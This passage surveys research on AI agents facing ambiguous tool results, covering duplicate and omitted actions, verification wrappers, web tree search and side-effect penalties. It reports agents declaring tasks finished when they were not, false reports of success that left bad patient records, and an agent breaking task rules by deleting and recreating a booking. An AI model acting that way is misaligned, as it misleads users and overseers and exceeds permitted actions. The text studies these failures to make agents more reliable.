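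The agent received the ambiguous reply in 310 episodes. In 63 of these it successfully looked up the affected booking or record before retrying, and in 12 it successfully retried first. In the remaining 235 it did neither, yet it submitted its work as finished in 214 of them. Across these 235 episodes, agents completed the task in 52 of the 119 where the operation had taken effect and in none of the 116 where it hadn't.

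Duplicates were much less common. Among the 157 episodes where the agent received the reply and the operation had taken effect, at most 17 contained one. The exact number isn't known because the researchers counted duplicates together with other violations of the tasks' rules.

The completion rate is low partly because many models failed most tasks even with an ordinary reply. But completion fell just as much for the two strongest models, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each completed 11 of 12 tasks with an ordinary reply, but with the ambiguous reply they completed 11 and 12 of 24, respectively. Each case was run only once, and the split by hidden world and the analysis of follow-up actions were devised after the original plan. The order of an agent's calls also doesn't show what it believed. It may have thought the operation had succeeded, or that checking was someone else's job.

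### How wording changes the choice

In *RetryBench*, Liu and colleagues reduced recovery to a single decision. In one example, a request to start a software build has timed out, and a lookup returns "not found". The prompt explains that this result may be out of date and that the original request may still take effect. It also gives the original request's key and states that repeating the request with this key is safe. The model then chooses whether to retry, wait, stop or leave the matter unresolved.

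The researchers added one line naming a second key and varied only how they described that key. Using it would not prevent a duplicate. GPT-5.6 Luna made 40 decisions for each description.

| Description of the extra key | Reused the valid key | Used the extra key | Left it unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra key | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
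| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |

The last description produced no duplicates, but it still kept Luna from safely finishing the task in 18 of 40 cases. A test that counted only duplicates would rate it as highly as "Alternative key string". Luna reused the valid key in 27 of 120 decisions under three further phrasings that suggested a recovery key, and in 113 of 120 under three further neutral phrasings. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose the valid key every time under all four original descriptions.

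Liu and colleagues found a smaller effect from the order of the options. In prompts that offered no key and said only that the evidence was weak, GPT-5.6 Terra chose to retry in 38 of 48 decisions when "retry" came first, and in 139 of 144 when it came later. GPT-5.4 showed the same tendency. These results show that a model's decision to retry can depend on details unrelated to whether retrying is safe. The experiments used four software tasks and ran the models with reasoning turned off, so the exact rates may not carry over to agents that think before acting.

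A model that declines to retry at one step may still retry a few steps later. In a separate test of single decisions, GPT-5.6 Sol left the outcome unresolved in all 128 cases. But in LIMBO, where it could make up to 40 tool calls, it duplicated 65 percent of late commits. The two tests used different tasks and settings.

### Checking added around a weaker model

In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) tested whether software could do the checking for the model. After an ambiguous failure, their wrapper looks for the intended effect and classifies it as present, absent or unknown. It resends the request, with a key, only if the effect appears absent. All agents used one small model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. One task was to activate a customer's account and send a welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice.

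At the highest fault rates, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with a duplicate from 72 to 20 percent on the customer task and from 76 to 20 percent on the invoice task. The prompt told the model to retry failed calls without checking and to leave out keys, so the 72 and 76 percent baselines don't show how it behaves without those instructions. Each figure comes from only 25 runs.

A separate test of the customer task, at medium fault rates, compared checking with retrying.

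| Method | Task success | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | about 58% | about 42% |
| Check, never retry | about 80% | about 20% |
| Check, retry if the effect seems absent | about 72% | about 28% |

The version that never retried did best, though its lead over the full wrapper is small and could be due to chance. The simulator can inject another fault on each retry, and the check may have missed an effect that was slow to appear. Mansoor and colleagues conclude that checking produced most of the benefit. Retries would have helped more if more of the original requests had failed outright.

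### Models that wait for a definite answer

In *FinalityBench*, three Gemini models each handled the same 86 cases and seldom acted too soon. They had to decide whether to ship goods while a payment was still pending, and they could query the payment's true status directly.

| System | Exactly right | Average loss per case |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.0% | $13.99 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.2% | $13.82 |
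| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 64.0% | $82.83 |
| Hand-written rule | 93.0% | $6.30 |

The loss is measured against the reference policy that knows each outcome in advance. Without being told to, the models followed much the same strategy as the hand-written rule, which waits for a final status before any irreversible action. They used the direct query in 99.6 percent of episodes, and in 0.4 percent they took an irreversible action before the payment's outcome existed. Most of their mistakes came from being too cautious, such as not shipping goods for a payment that later settled.

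Among the hand-written policies tested on the full set of 321 cases, the one that waited for a final status did best and was exactly right in 85.4 percent of runs. A policy that shipped at the first sign of payment came second, at 65.7 percent, because most payments in the benchmark settle. But on the twin pairs it lost an average of 113 dollars when the payment settled and 394 dollars when it failed, which made it the worst policy on these pairs, slightly behind one that acted at random.

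Another policy repeatedly read the company's own records, which could be out of date because of faults. It was right in 54.0 percent of single runs, but it got only 17.4 percent of cases right under all five random fault patterns. The rule based on the direct query scored 85.4 percent on both measures.

### Why the agents failed in different ways

The common failure is duplication in LIMBO and omission in *AGIBenchmark*. This difference doesn't show that one kind of agent is more careful than the other. An agent that treats every unclear reply as a failure and resends the request will never omit an order, but it will duplicate every order that had already gone through. If it instead treats every unclear reply as a success, it will duplicate none but omit every order that failed.

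The replies probably account for some of the difference. Agents are more likely to retry after a timeout, which looks like a failure, than after "submitted", which looks like progress. The instructions also differed, since LIMBO's tasks required each action to happen exactly once and included a warning that the agent might have uncertain operations to report. LIMBO also tested mostly stronger models than *AGIBenchmark*, so comparing the two studies can't show how much each factor contributes.

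Models in *FinalityBench* almost always looked up the true outcome. *AGIBenchmark* used a similar status, but its models looked up the outcome before retrying in only a fifth of the episodes where they received the ambiguous reply. The *FinalityBench* prompt explained that a submitted payment has no outcome until the processor produces one, and its whole task was to decide whether a payment was final. An agent booking a train, by contrast, may see the booking as one step among many. This suggests that agents sometimes fail to notice that an outcome is uncertain, even when they would know how to check it.

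The agent could therefore be more likely to leave the machine without its replacement part after seeing a page that says "Order submitted, awaiting confirmation" than after a timeout. A developer who tested the agent only with timeouts might conclude that its main fault was ordering too many parts.

### Better models or better tools

For faults that a read-back can resolve, the evidence suggests that agents will stop making these mistakes as models improve. In LIMBO, GPT-4.1 produced duplicates in 83 percent of such episodes, while the four best models did so in 1 percent or less. Li estimated that, for these faults, the model accounted for 53 percent of the explained variation in duplicates, and the tool's contract (whether it accepts keys and how its lookups work) accounted for 30 percent. These shares depend on which models a study includes. In a test with only frontier models, the model's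 share fell to 39 percent.

Better judgement can also help when an agent can't determine the outcome by checking. GPT-6 Astra's late-commit rate was 25 percent, compared with 68 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 on the same tools. In one of Li's recorded runs, Astra received a timeout, looked for the post, didn't find it, and declined to publish again. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) recommends a general form of this policy, in which the agent continues when the evidence and the tool's guarantees support it, and otherwise reports the outcome as unknown or hands the matter over. But someone must be available to take over, and the task may stay unfinished until they do.

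The evidence for the other view, that tools have to change, is stronger for late commits and repeated delivery. There, the contract accounted for 81 percent of the explained variation and the model for 8 percent. Li also tested an ideal assistant that knew about every request in flight and blocked any retry that would cause a duplicate. With the standard services, it still reached only 87 percent exactly-once success. Nearly all the remaining duplicates came from repeated delivery of writes without keys, which nothing on the agent's side can prevent. No real model could know as much, so better models alone would not close the gap.

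Agents with keys still need a competent model. Someone or something has to attach the key to the first request and reuse it, and Luna sometimes chose the wrong key even with the right one in front of it. Software can do that job, as it did in LIMBO, but it has a harder time fixing omissions of the kind seen in *AGIBenchmark*. A key would have made it safe for those agents to resend their requests, yet in 235 of 310 episodes they neither successfully checked the outcome nor successfully retried. They would first have had to recognize that "submitted" left the outcome unknown.

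## Screens, the back button and search by trial

An agent operating ordinary software usually judges an outcome from a screenshot or the page's text. In the part order, the basket page doesn't show the shop's order record or anything in tabs the agent hasn't opened, such as the order list. A form in another tab may contain an unsaved new delivery address, so the account still has the old one. A background job may also turn a queued request into an order without changing the basket page.

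Page text can cover parts of a page that don't fit on the screen, but it can also leave things out. Dihan and colleagues give their web agent, WebOperator, the page's accessibility tree. This is a structured description of the page's elements that screen readers also use. If the tree is too long for the model, they include only the elements in view. The tree doesn't contain pop-up alerts, so they add those separately. Without them, the agent would miss an alert that said "Order received".

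### What one screenshot can establish

Abrich expresses this limit as a formula. Let Y be 1 if the full state at the end of a task is correct and 0 if it is not. Let S be the visible state of the open window, and O a single screenshot of it. The argument applies when the part of the state that determines Y is off-screen or outside the agent's memory, as when another worker has saved a record. Then

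I(Y; O | S) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Once S is known, the screenshot adds nothing about whether the task is complete. For any checker that sees only the screenshot, it follows that

Pr(pass and Y = 0 | S) = Pr(pass | S) × Pr(Y = 0 | S).

Suppose that no order exists in half of the cases where the basket page appears after a timeout. A checker that passes every such page as "order placed" is wrong half the time. If it passes only a fifth of them, it wrongly passes 10 percent of all the pages, but half of its passes are still wrong. It can avoid wrong passes entirely only by passing none.

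Screenshots can still be evidence of completion. A confirmation page with an order number is strong evidence of an order, because shops rarely show that page unless an order was placed, so Pr(Y = 0 | S) in the formula is small. The proof also assumes that O and Y are independent given S, so someone has to judge for each application whether the deciding facts are out of view. If they are, the checker needs another source, such as the reopened record, the unvisited tab or a durable log. The same limit applies to graders that judge a finished task from its last screenshot.

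### Checking only the actions that commit something

Abrich built CommitJIT, a program that runs around an agent and checks only the steps that change lasting state, because false alarms add up. If a checker wrongly rejects 5 percent of correct steps, independently of one another, the probability of at least one false alarm in 25 correct steps is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72 percent. If only two of those steps change lasting state and the program checks only those, the probability is just under 10 percent. This approach depends on recognizing every action that changes lasting state, since the program doesn't check an action it mistakes for navigation.

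Before a write, CommitJIT checks the values against the task's source documents and rules, and records the write as pending in a log on disk. After the write, it looks for the saved values on the resulting page. If they aren't there, it can reopen the record, use a separate read-only session or query a database. When the record is wrong, it reports the differing fields to the agent and allows up to two repairs, then stops and requests human input.

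Abrich measures *silent errors*, runs that end with a report of success although the task failed or the agent broke a rule. In the table, a verified completion is a correct run that also ends with a report of success.

| Test | Runs | Silent errors, without → with CommitJIT | Verified completions, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERPBench (business software) | 16 | 31.3% → 0% | 68.8% → 81.3% |
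| OS-Harm (desktop safety) | 20 | 35.0% → 5.0% | 60.0% → 60.0% |
| HealthAdminBench, strict settings | 52 | 61.5% → 1.9% | 38.5% → 11.5% |
| HealthAdminBench, no clinic policies supplied | 135 | 32.6% → 17.8% | 6.7% → 3.7% |
| MedHarnessBench (clinical tasks) | 12 | 91.7% → 0% | 8.3% → 0% |

In the medical tests, much of the improvement came from declining to report success. Under the strict settings, CommitJIT handed 45 of 52 runs to a person, and on MedHarnessBench it verified none. The gain on ERPBench could be due to chance. Abrich also heads the company that sells the software.

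Unvisited tabs caused some of the false alarms. In 24 runs on clinic administration, reloading a single tab reduced silent errors from 70.8 to 45.8 percent, but it led to the rejection of five correct runs whose evidence was spread over several tabs. When CommitJIT tracked patients and other records across tabs, verified completions rose from 20.8 to 45.8 percent. That comparison used a second set of runs, in which the agent did better even without CommitJIT, so tracking may not explain the whole increase.

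Abrich also tested checkers that saw only pixels. A small visual model judged each desktop run from a single screenshot. It rated a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one 52 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. This fits the argument about single screenshots but doesn't prove it, because a weak model can also miss visible evidence. On four other applications, training a model on the first and last screenshots raised the figure from 63 to 79 percent. With its threshold adjusted, that model caught 52 percent of failures and wrongly rejected 7 percent of successes. According to Abrich, the failures it missed were in files, mail folders or settings, which pixels alone could not show.

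Page text can be enough to show an agent that its save went through if the application lists what the agent has saved. The first version of Abrich's paper reported that agents restarted after a crash duplicated a record in 10 or 11 of 16 runs, depending on the model. But those agents saw only buttons, links and form fields, so they often couldn't see the record they had already saved. Abrich withdrew the result in December 2026 and reran the test, this time giving agents the page's visible text. None of the 32 runs produced a duplicate, with or without CommitJIT. Without CommitJIT, every restarted agent had the saved record in its page text before it saved again, 12 of them after opening a list or search page.

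The rerun changed six things at once, so it can't show which one prevented the duplicates. It also covered only crashes after a confirmed save. Abrich names three cases that still need a log and a read-back: writes that land after the agent has looked, several workers on the same job, and records that no list or search shows. The part order after a timeout may be an example of the first case.

### Three ways of going back

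An agent can also use the screen to explore by *tree search*. It tries an action, looks at the result and, if the result is poor, returns to an earlier page and tries something else. Each node in the tree is a state the agent has reached, and each branch is an action. The method works well in chess programs, where taking back a move restores the whole position. On a website, the agent can return to the earlier page, but the server's state may have changed in the meantime.

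*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to simulated websites. The search raised GPT-4o's success rate on the VisualWebArena benchmark from 18.9 to 26.4 percent. To return to a chosen node in the search tree, it reset the environment and repeated all the actions that had led there, because the browser's "back" command can lose the scroll position and any text the agent has typed.

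The table compares these two methods with WebOperator's.

| Method | How the agent returns | What happens to an order placed on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Browser "back" | displays the previous page | the order remains |
| Reset and replay | resets the environment and repeats the earlier actions | the order disappears only if the reset restores the shop's database, and repeating the press places another |
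| WebOperator | opens a nearby page by its address and repeats the last few steps | the order remains, and the agent stops returning to pages from before it |

The search cannot reset a real shop. If it explores three branches that all begin after "Place order", and presses the button again to reach the second and third, it places three orders, costing 360 pounds in total. Koh and colleagues recognize this danger and give placing an order as an example of an action that is hard to undo. For real use, they suggest excluding such actions from the search, perhaps with a classifier that predicts them.

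Some later designs still treat the page as the state. *BEAP-Agent* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) defines each state of a desktop as a unique "page configuration". When the agent gives up on a path, one component generates the actions to go back, and another uses the current page and the history to judge whether the agent has recovered. The agent backtracked in 35.8 percent of its tasks, and 65.5 percent of its attempts succeeded. Under this definition, the basket page is the same state before and after the order, so an agent that returned to it would count as recovered even if the shop had charged the card.

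### WebOperator and the part order

Dihan and colleagues designed WebOperator to avoid that mistake. Its search works in four steps:

1. Before an action, a simple rule guesses from the control whether the action could change persistent state. If the user is logged in, the rule flags most buttons and any text field that the agent submits with Enter. It treats links as safe, along with buttons labelled "back", "search" or similar. The search generally tries safe actions first and postpones the flagged ones.
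2. When the agent acts, WebOperator examines the requests that the browser sends. It treats GET requests, which normally fetch data, as harmless. It treats POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests as signs of a lasting change.
3. After a lasting change, it discards all earlier nodes and makes the current page the root of a new tree.
4. To return to a node that is still in the tree, it opens a parallel tab. There it loads the nearest page that it can reach by address and that stays the same when reloaded, and repeats the remaining clicks and typing. Along the way, it compares what it sees with snapshots from the first visit. If they don't match, it closes the tab and looks for another action.

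The rule in the first step is deliberately cautious, and the request check confirmed only about 37 percent of the actions it flagged.

In the part order, "Place order" is a button and the buyer is logged in, so WebOperator flags the press and postpones it. When the agent later presses the button, the browser sends a POST request and WebOperator discards every page saved before the press. If the order exists, this is the right response because it stops the agent from treating the old basket page as a state it can return to. If the request never reached the shop, the agent loses only some saved pages.

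However, after discarding the old tree, the agent still doesn't know whether an order exists. The root of the new tree is another basket page with the same button, so the agent can propose pressing it again. The model receives short summaries of recent steps, which may mention the timeout, but the search algorithm doesn't record that an order may have been placed or require the agent to open the order list before pressing again.

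The first rule also fails if the buyer checks out as a guest, because it treats every action as safe when nobody is logged in. The agent may therefore press "Place order" early in its search, and WebOperator would detect the POST request only after sending it. The same would happen if the shop's designers had made the control a link styled as a button.

### When request types mislead

A request's type shows what kind of operation the website's developers declared, but the server can do something else. Some sites use POST for searches or visitor statistics, which change nothing the user cares about. After such a request, WebOperator would discard a search tree it could still use, wasting effort without causing harm.

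Mistakes in the other direction are more serious. Suppose an old shop's website uses a GET request to add a part to the basket whenever someone follows a link. WebOperator would treat the request as harmless and keep the earlier nodes. If it later replayed a path that included the link, it would add a second part. In the published algorithm, the agent performs each action before comparing the resulting page with its snapshot, so even if it found a mismatch, the second part would already be in the basket. Closing the parallel tab would not remove the part, because both tabs use the same account.

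Dihan and colleagues acknowledge that their rules can miss destructive actions, and describe the parallel tab as a reliable backup. The parallel tab protects the page in the main tab, including any half-completed form, but it can't protect the shop's records from a write that the replay itself sends.

Other changes may produce no request when the agent acts. A page can write to the browser's own storage, which Dihan and colleagues count as persistent state, without contacting a server. An editor may save a draft a minute after the agent stops typing, and another user or a scheduled job can change the server without using the agent's browser. Even a POST request shows only that the browser tried to send something, not that the shop received it.

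### What matching snapshots miss

Suppose the request check had missed the press and the agent then tried to return to the earlier basket page. WebOperator would load that page in a parallel tab and compare it with the snapshot. The pages would match, because the part is still in the basket after the timeout. The agent would continue as if it had restored the old state, even though a warehouse worker might already be packing the part.

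Comparing every pixel or word of the two pages would give the same result, since the pages are identical. WebOperator compares only part of the page. It looks for the element the agent is about to use, checks properties such as its label and value, and compares the elements around it. It might therefore miss a counter in the page header that had changed from "Orders (0)" to "Orders (1)".

*SynWeaver* (2026), a method for generating training tasks for web agents, uses a comparison that would miss the counter even inside the area. It checks that two pages have the same address, then removes all digits from their accessibility trees and counts the matching rows. If enough rows match, it treats the pages as the same state. "Orders (0)" and "Orders (1)" become identical, as do a basket with one part and a basket with two.

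Such loose comparisons make sense because clocks, advertisements and view counts change all the time, and an exact comparison would often reject a page that was fine for the next click. But the agent also needs to know whether its earlier actions had lasting effects, and the page around a button mainly shows whether the next click will work. For the part order, the agent could save the order list before pressing the button and compare it with the list afterwards. That would take two extra page loads, and an empty list would still be hard to interpret because of delays.

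WebOperator's test results mostly concern the first question. Using GPT-4o, it completed 54.6 percent of the 812 tasks in the WebArena benchmark. Dihan and colleagues also added its components one at a time on a set of 155 tasks. An agent that considered several actions but could not go back completed 54.8 percent. Adding simple tree search lowered this to 51.6 percent, and handling destructive actions left it unchanged. A better rule for choosing actions raised it to 58.7 percent, and the parallel tab raised it to 60.0 percent, a gain of two tasks. These figures measure completed tasks rather than unwanted side effects, so they can't show whether WebOperator left fewer lasting changes than other agents.

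### Failed attempts that leave changes behind

An attempt that a search abandons as a failed branch may already have altered a record. *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by giving six agents 28 tasks in Windows programs, including dental-practice and hospital software that people normally operate by hand. Each run began in a fresh virtual machine. Afterwards, validators checked relevant files, database rows, returned values or application settings instead of relying on the agent's own report.

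The table shows the percentage of tasks with each outcome when experts wrote the instructions.

| Agent | Completed correctly | Failed, state still valid | Reported success, but result invalid | Failed and left unintended changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0 | 7.1 | 14.3 | 3.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.4 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.9 | 21.4 | 28.6 | 7.1 |
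| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 7.1 | 85.7 | 0 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.6 | 96.4 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers repeated the tasks with instructions that a model had generated from screen recordings, for a total of 336 runs. Agents failed in 167 of these and left unintended changes in 8. The number of runs with unintended changes is low partly because GPT-5.4, which accounts for 54 of the failures, completed only one task under each set of instructions and so had few chances to cause damage.

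False reports of success were more common, with 38 across both sets of instructions. Some involved only a wrong answer, such as an incorrect patient identifier, but others left bad records. In one run, an agent added a patient to the dental software and reported success with plausible details, but the database contained the insurance number 4212505 instead of 1234567890. Someone relying on the report would have had no reason to check the record.

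Reintjes and colleagues ran each combination of agent, task and instructions only once, so small differences between agents mean little. The fresh virtual machines also make the test easier than real work in one respect. If an agent in real use fails after filling in only part of a patient record, its next attempt starts with that partial record already in the database.

### Finding a wrong record and repairing it

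An agent may find an error and still be unable to correct it. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) describes a case called Ghost Commit, in which an application accepts the agent's choice but stores a different value. In a clinic-booking task, Claude Opus 5 chose an appointment time, and the system changed it. The paper compares runs where the change happened while the agent could still edit its selection with runs where it happened at submission, after which the interface allowed no edits.

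The agent reread the record and detected the altered value every time. It recovered in all 7 runs where the change came before submission, but in none of the 3 where it came at submission. In those three, it tried to delete the appointment and create a new one, which the task's rules prohibited, when it could have reported the problem within the rules.

The comparison is exploratory. Each timing used a single version of the task, so the repeated runs don't measure how the result would vary across tasks. The timing also changed which repairs were available, so the failures may reflect the stricter rules as much as the agent's judgement. But better detection would not have helped in these three runs, because the agent had already found the error. Systems that hold an effect for review before releasing it aim to let the agent correct errors while it still can.

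An agent that searches or plans from remembered pages also faces the reverse problem, in which the world changes but the remembered screen stays the same. In another clinic task, Kadu and colleagues changed the location of a session after the booking site had displayed it. Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in none of 16 cases when the confirmation step showed nothing extra, in 2 of 16 when it included a reminder to check and a link to the original page, and in 15 of 16 when it showed the current location.

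The same model had no such difficulty in an insurance task, where the payment limit changed before the agent approved a claim. It rechecked the policy without prompting and was right in all 10 cases. The wording of the instructions may explain some of the difference. The insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at the time of approval, while the clinic instructions contained no similar hint that the information might change.

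## Side-effect penalties and the effects they cannot see

Checking for an order or a saved record requires knowing which effect to look for. AI safety researchers have also tried a more general approach, the *impact measure*, which reduces the agent's reward according to how much it changes the world, whatever the change. The change is measured against a baseline, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

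Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward for a step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁),

where r is the task reward, sₜ₊₁ is the state after the action, s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state and d is the deviation between them. The number β sets how much the deviation counts. A robot that could save a moment by walking into a vase should go around it, but a robot told to make an omelette has to break eggs. A ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the moment saved by breaking the vase but not the reward for the omelette. The part order resembles the omelette, because the buyer wants one lasting change, though not two.

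### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. It works badly when other people are also changing things. Their changes count against the agent, so it gains by preventing them. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this *interference* with a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent takes the dish off the belt to keep the world as it was. A shopping agent with this baseline might cancel a colleague's order.

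Another baseline is the world if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But it may have a reason to undo its own work, which the researchers call *offsetting*. In their example, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties. A shopping agent that earns its reward when the confirmation page appears could similarly cancel the order afterwards.

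The *stepwise inaction* baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalized once for each change, when it makes it, so offsetting no longer helps. But comparing the two states immediately would miss delayed effects, because a vase put on the belt is still intact one step later. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate both versions of the world forward, with the agent doing nothing further in either, and compare what happens. For a late commit, this simulation has to run until after the shop creates the order, so it needs a model of how long requests can stay in flight.

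Doing nothing can also be the wrong comparison. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so compared with this baseline the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a different baseline: what would happen if nobody deployed the agent, including whatever people would do themselves. It treats this baseline as the threshold between helpful and harmful performance, not as a measure of change. Without an agent, the buyer would probably have ordered the replacement part themselves, so this baseline includes one order. An agent that places no order leaves the buyer worse off than having no agent.

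### Reachability and attainable utility

Krakovna and colleagues measure deviation by what the agent can still bring about. The *reachability* of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps from x to y, γ is a discount factor of at most 1, and the maximum runs over all policies. With γ = 1, it is the highest probability of ever reaching y. An obvious penalty is 1 − R(s; s′), the difficulty of getting from the current state s back to the baseline state s′. But this takes its maximum value of 1 after any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one.

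*Relative reachability* instead averages the loss of reachability over all states x:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where |S| is the number of states. Breaking more vases puts more states out of reach, so it costs more.

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) uses a set of auxiliary goals instead of states. In the version given by Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, the reward for action a in state s is

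R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where n is the number of auxiliary goals, ∅ means doing nothing, and Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could expect under goal i after the action. The weight λ plays the same part as β. The idea is that an action that changes the agent's prospects under many different goals probably also affects things people care about. Because of the absolute value, the agent pays for gaining abilities as well as for losing them.

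The early evidence comes from gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and deviation measure and averaged the results over 20 training runs.

| Test | Unwanted behavior | Penalties that led to it |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi | taking the dish off the belt | relative reachability and attainable utility, with the starting state as baseline |
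| Vase | putting the vase back on the belt | most penalties that also charge for reversible changes, with the never-acted baseline |
| Box | pushing a box into a corner, where it gets stuck | simple unreachability, with every baseline |

Relative reachability and attainable utility passed all three tests with the stepwise baseline, but only the box test shows that a penalty can improve behavior. On a scale from 0 for the unwanted behavior to 1 for the best, an agent with no penalty scored 0 in the box test, 0.8 in the sushi test and 0.98 in the vase test, so the last two mainly show which penalties make behavior worse. The researchers also chose the best β for each penalty in each test, and gave the agent a perfect simulator of what would happen if it did nothing. They describe exact relative reachability as intractable beyond gridworlds because it compares every pair of states.

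### The penalty for one order

A model of the part order needs only two states, "not ordered" and "ordered". Assume that a press always creates an order, that nobody can cancel it, and that γ = 1. From "not ordered", the agent can reach both states, but from "ordered" it can reach only "ordered". Compared with doing nothing, the penalty for pressing is

d = ½ × [(1 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0.5.

If the agent could cancel and return exactly to "not ordered", the penalty would be 0. With γ = 0.99 it would be 0.005, because getting back would take one step.

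Suppose the agent's model merges the two states because they show the same basket page. The merged state is reachable from itself, so the penalty is 0 even though the shop has charged 120 pounds. This can happen even if the merger satisfies the conditions for a bisimulation. The formula is the same as before, but the model's states no longer record the charge.

Separating the states does not by itself prevent a duplicate order. In a model with zero, one or two orders, each press makes one of the three states unreachable and so incurs a penalty of 1/3. Suppose the agent earns one point for each confirmation page, and each press produces one with probability c. Both presses are worthwhile if c is greater than β/3, so any β that permits the order the buyer wants also permits the duplicate. The task reward has to distinguish the two, for example by rewarding only the first order. The agent then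 also needs to know whether it has already placed an order.

AUP's result depends on the auxiliary goals. Suppose the buyer's account holds 500 pounds, the agent can't cancel the order or add money, and the press, timeout and reload together count as one step.

| Auxiliary goal, scored at the end of the session | Value if the agent orders | Value if it does nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
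| One point if the basket page is on display | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One point per pound in the account | 380 | 500 | 120 |

Before multiplying by λ, the penalty is 0 with the first goal alone, 120 with the second alone and 60 with both. Adding more goals about the basket page, even random ones, would not help. If later pages appear with the same probabilities whether or not an order exists, the order does not change the value of any goal that depends only on pages, so the penalty from those goals alone is always 0. Turner and colleagues also drew their auxiliary goals at random, but over complete states of the gridworld.

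### What partial observability changes

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, classify unwanted side effects by seven properties, including severity, reversibility, frequency and observability (full, partial or absent). They distinguish observing an effect from recognizing that it is unwanted. For example, a robot may detect a scratch it made on a wall but have no information that the owner minds.

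Of the ten methods Saisubramanian and colleagues summarize, five, including relative reachability, assume that the agent can observe the effects. They list the other five, including AUP, as indifferent to observability. AUP can still miss hidden effects, however. They note that it assumes the agent's description of the state is sufficient to calculate the deviation, and a description that contains only the basket page is not sufficient.

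In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, which offers arguments rather than experiments, Schimpf and Fluri write that AUP as published requires full observability but should work wherever an agent can learn a value function, which it can do under partial observability. The part order shows a gap in this argument, because an agent could learn exactly how well it can achieve each goal about the page and still get a penalty of 0 for ordering. Schimpf and Fluri also write that simulating delayed effects becomes less reliable the further ahead the agent looks, because its uncertainty accumulates.

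Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, start from the fact that agents have imperfect models of the world and must use them to calculate both the baseline and the deviation. For POMDPs, they sketch an impact measure that compares two sequences of observations, with the agent predicting its next observation from its past ones. Such a measure can penalize pressing the button, since the press leads to a timeout message. But after the timeout, it gives the same result whether or not the order exists, because the agent has received the same observations in both cases. Naiff and Goel leave open whether an agent could learn a suitable measure from human data, whether a capable agent could get around it, and whether it would still match what people mean by impact after the agent's model improved.

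They also review an older proposal to compare a very long list of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, with their expected values in the baseline. The number of orders at the shop could be one of these facts, but someone would have to include it and the agent would have to estimate it.

Marklund and colleagues extend their definition to POMDPs by adding observations to a model whose rewards still depend on the full state. A duplicate order therefore lowers the agent's measured performance even if the agent never sees it. The definition suits an analyst who can describe the whole state, but the agent can't calculate its own measured performance from its screen.

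### Hidden goals and hidden effects

Turner and colleagues also use a POMDP, but in theirs the agent sees the whole physical state. What it can't see is the objective. A person knows the true reward function and reveals it at some later time, and until then the agent has only probabilities for what it might be. If the person reveals it with probability p at each step, the agent's best policy before then is to maximize

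R′(s) = (1 − p) E[R(s)] + p E[V*(s)]

with a suitably reduced discount factor. Both averages run over the possible reward functions. The first term is the reward the agent expects now, and the second is how well it could do from this state after learning the true objective. The agent therefore has a reason to keep its options open, which is also what AUP encourages.

To test the idea, the researchers ran agents in two gridworlds and revealed a new goal after ten steps. Across 1,000 random goals, an AUP agent did better than an ordinary one 78 percent of the time in a world with a box that could get stuck, but only 49 percent of the time in a world with a person to avoid. The researchers say they don't know why. When the true goal included a penalty for the specific damage in each world, the AUP agent did much better in both.

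In the shop, an agent of this kind would know that an order exists but not whether the buyer wants one part, two or none. It might choose a seller that accepts cancellations. The theorem does not cover the situation after the timeout, when the agent knows that the buyer wants one part but not whether an order exists.

### Effects on what people know

A sent message may change little except what its recipient knows. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) use the title term for changes in what people or other agents know or believe, when those changes were not an explicit part of the actor's objective. An agent can cause such effects by creating false beliefs, leaving people ignorant of something they used to know, or revealing true information that does harm, such as the plans for a surprise party.

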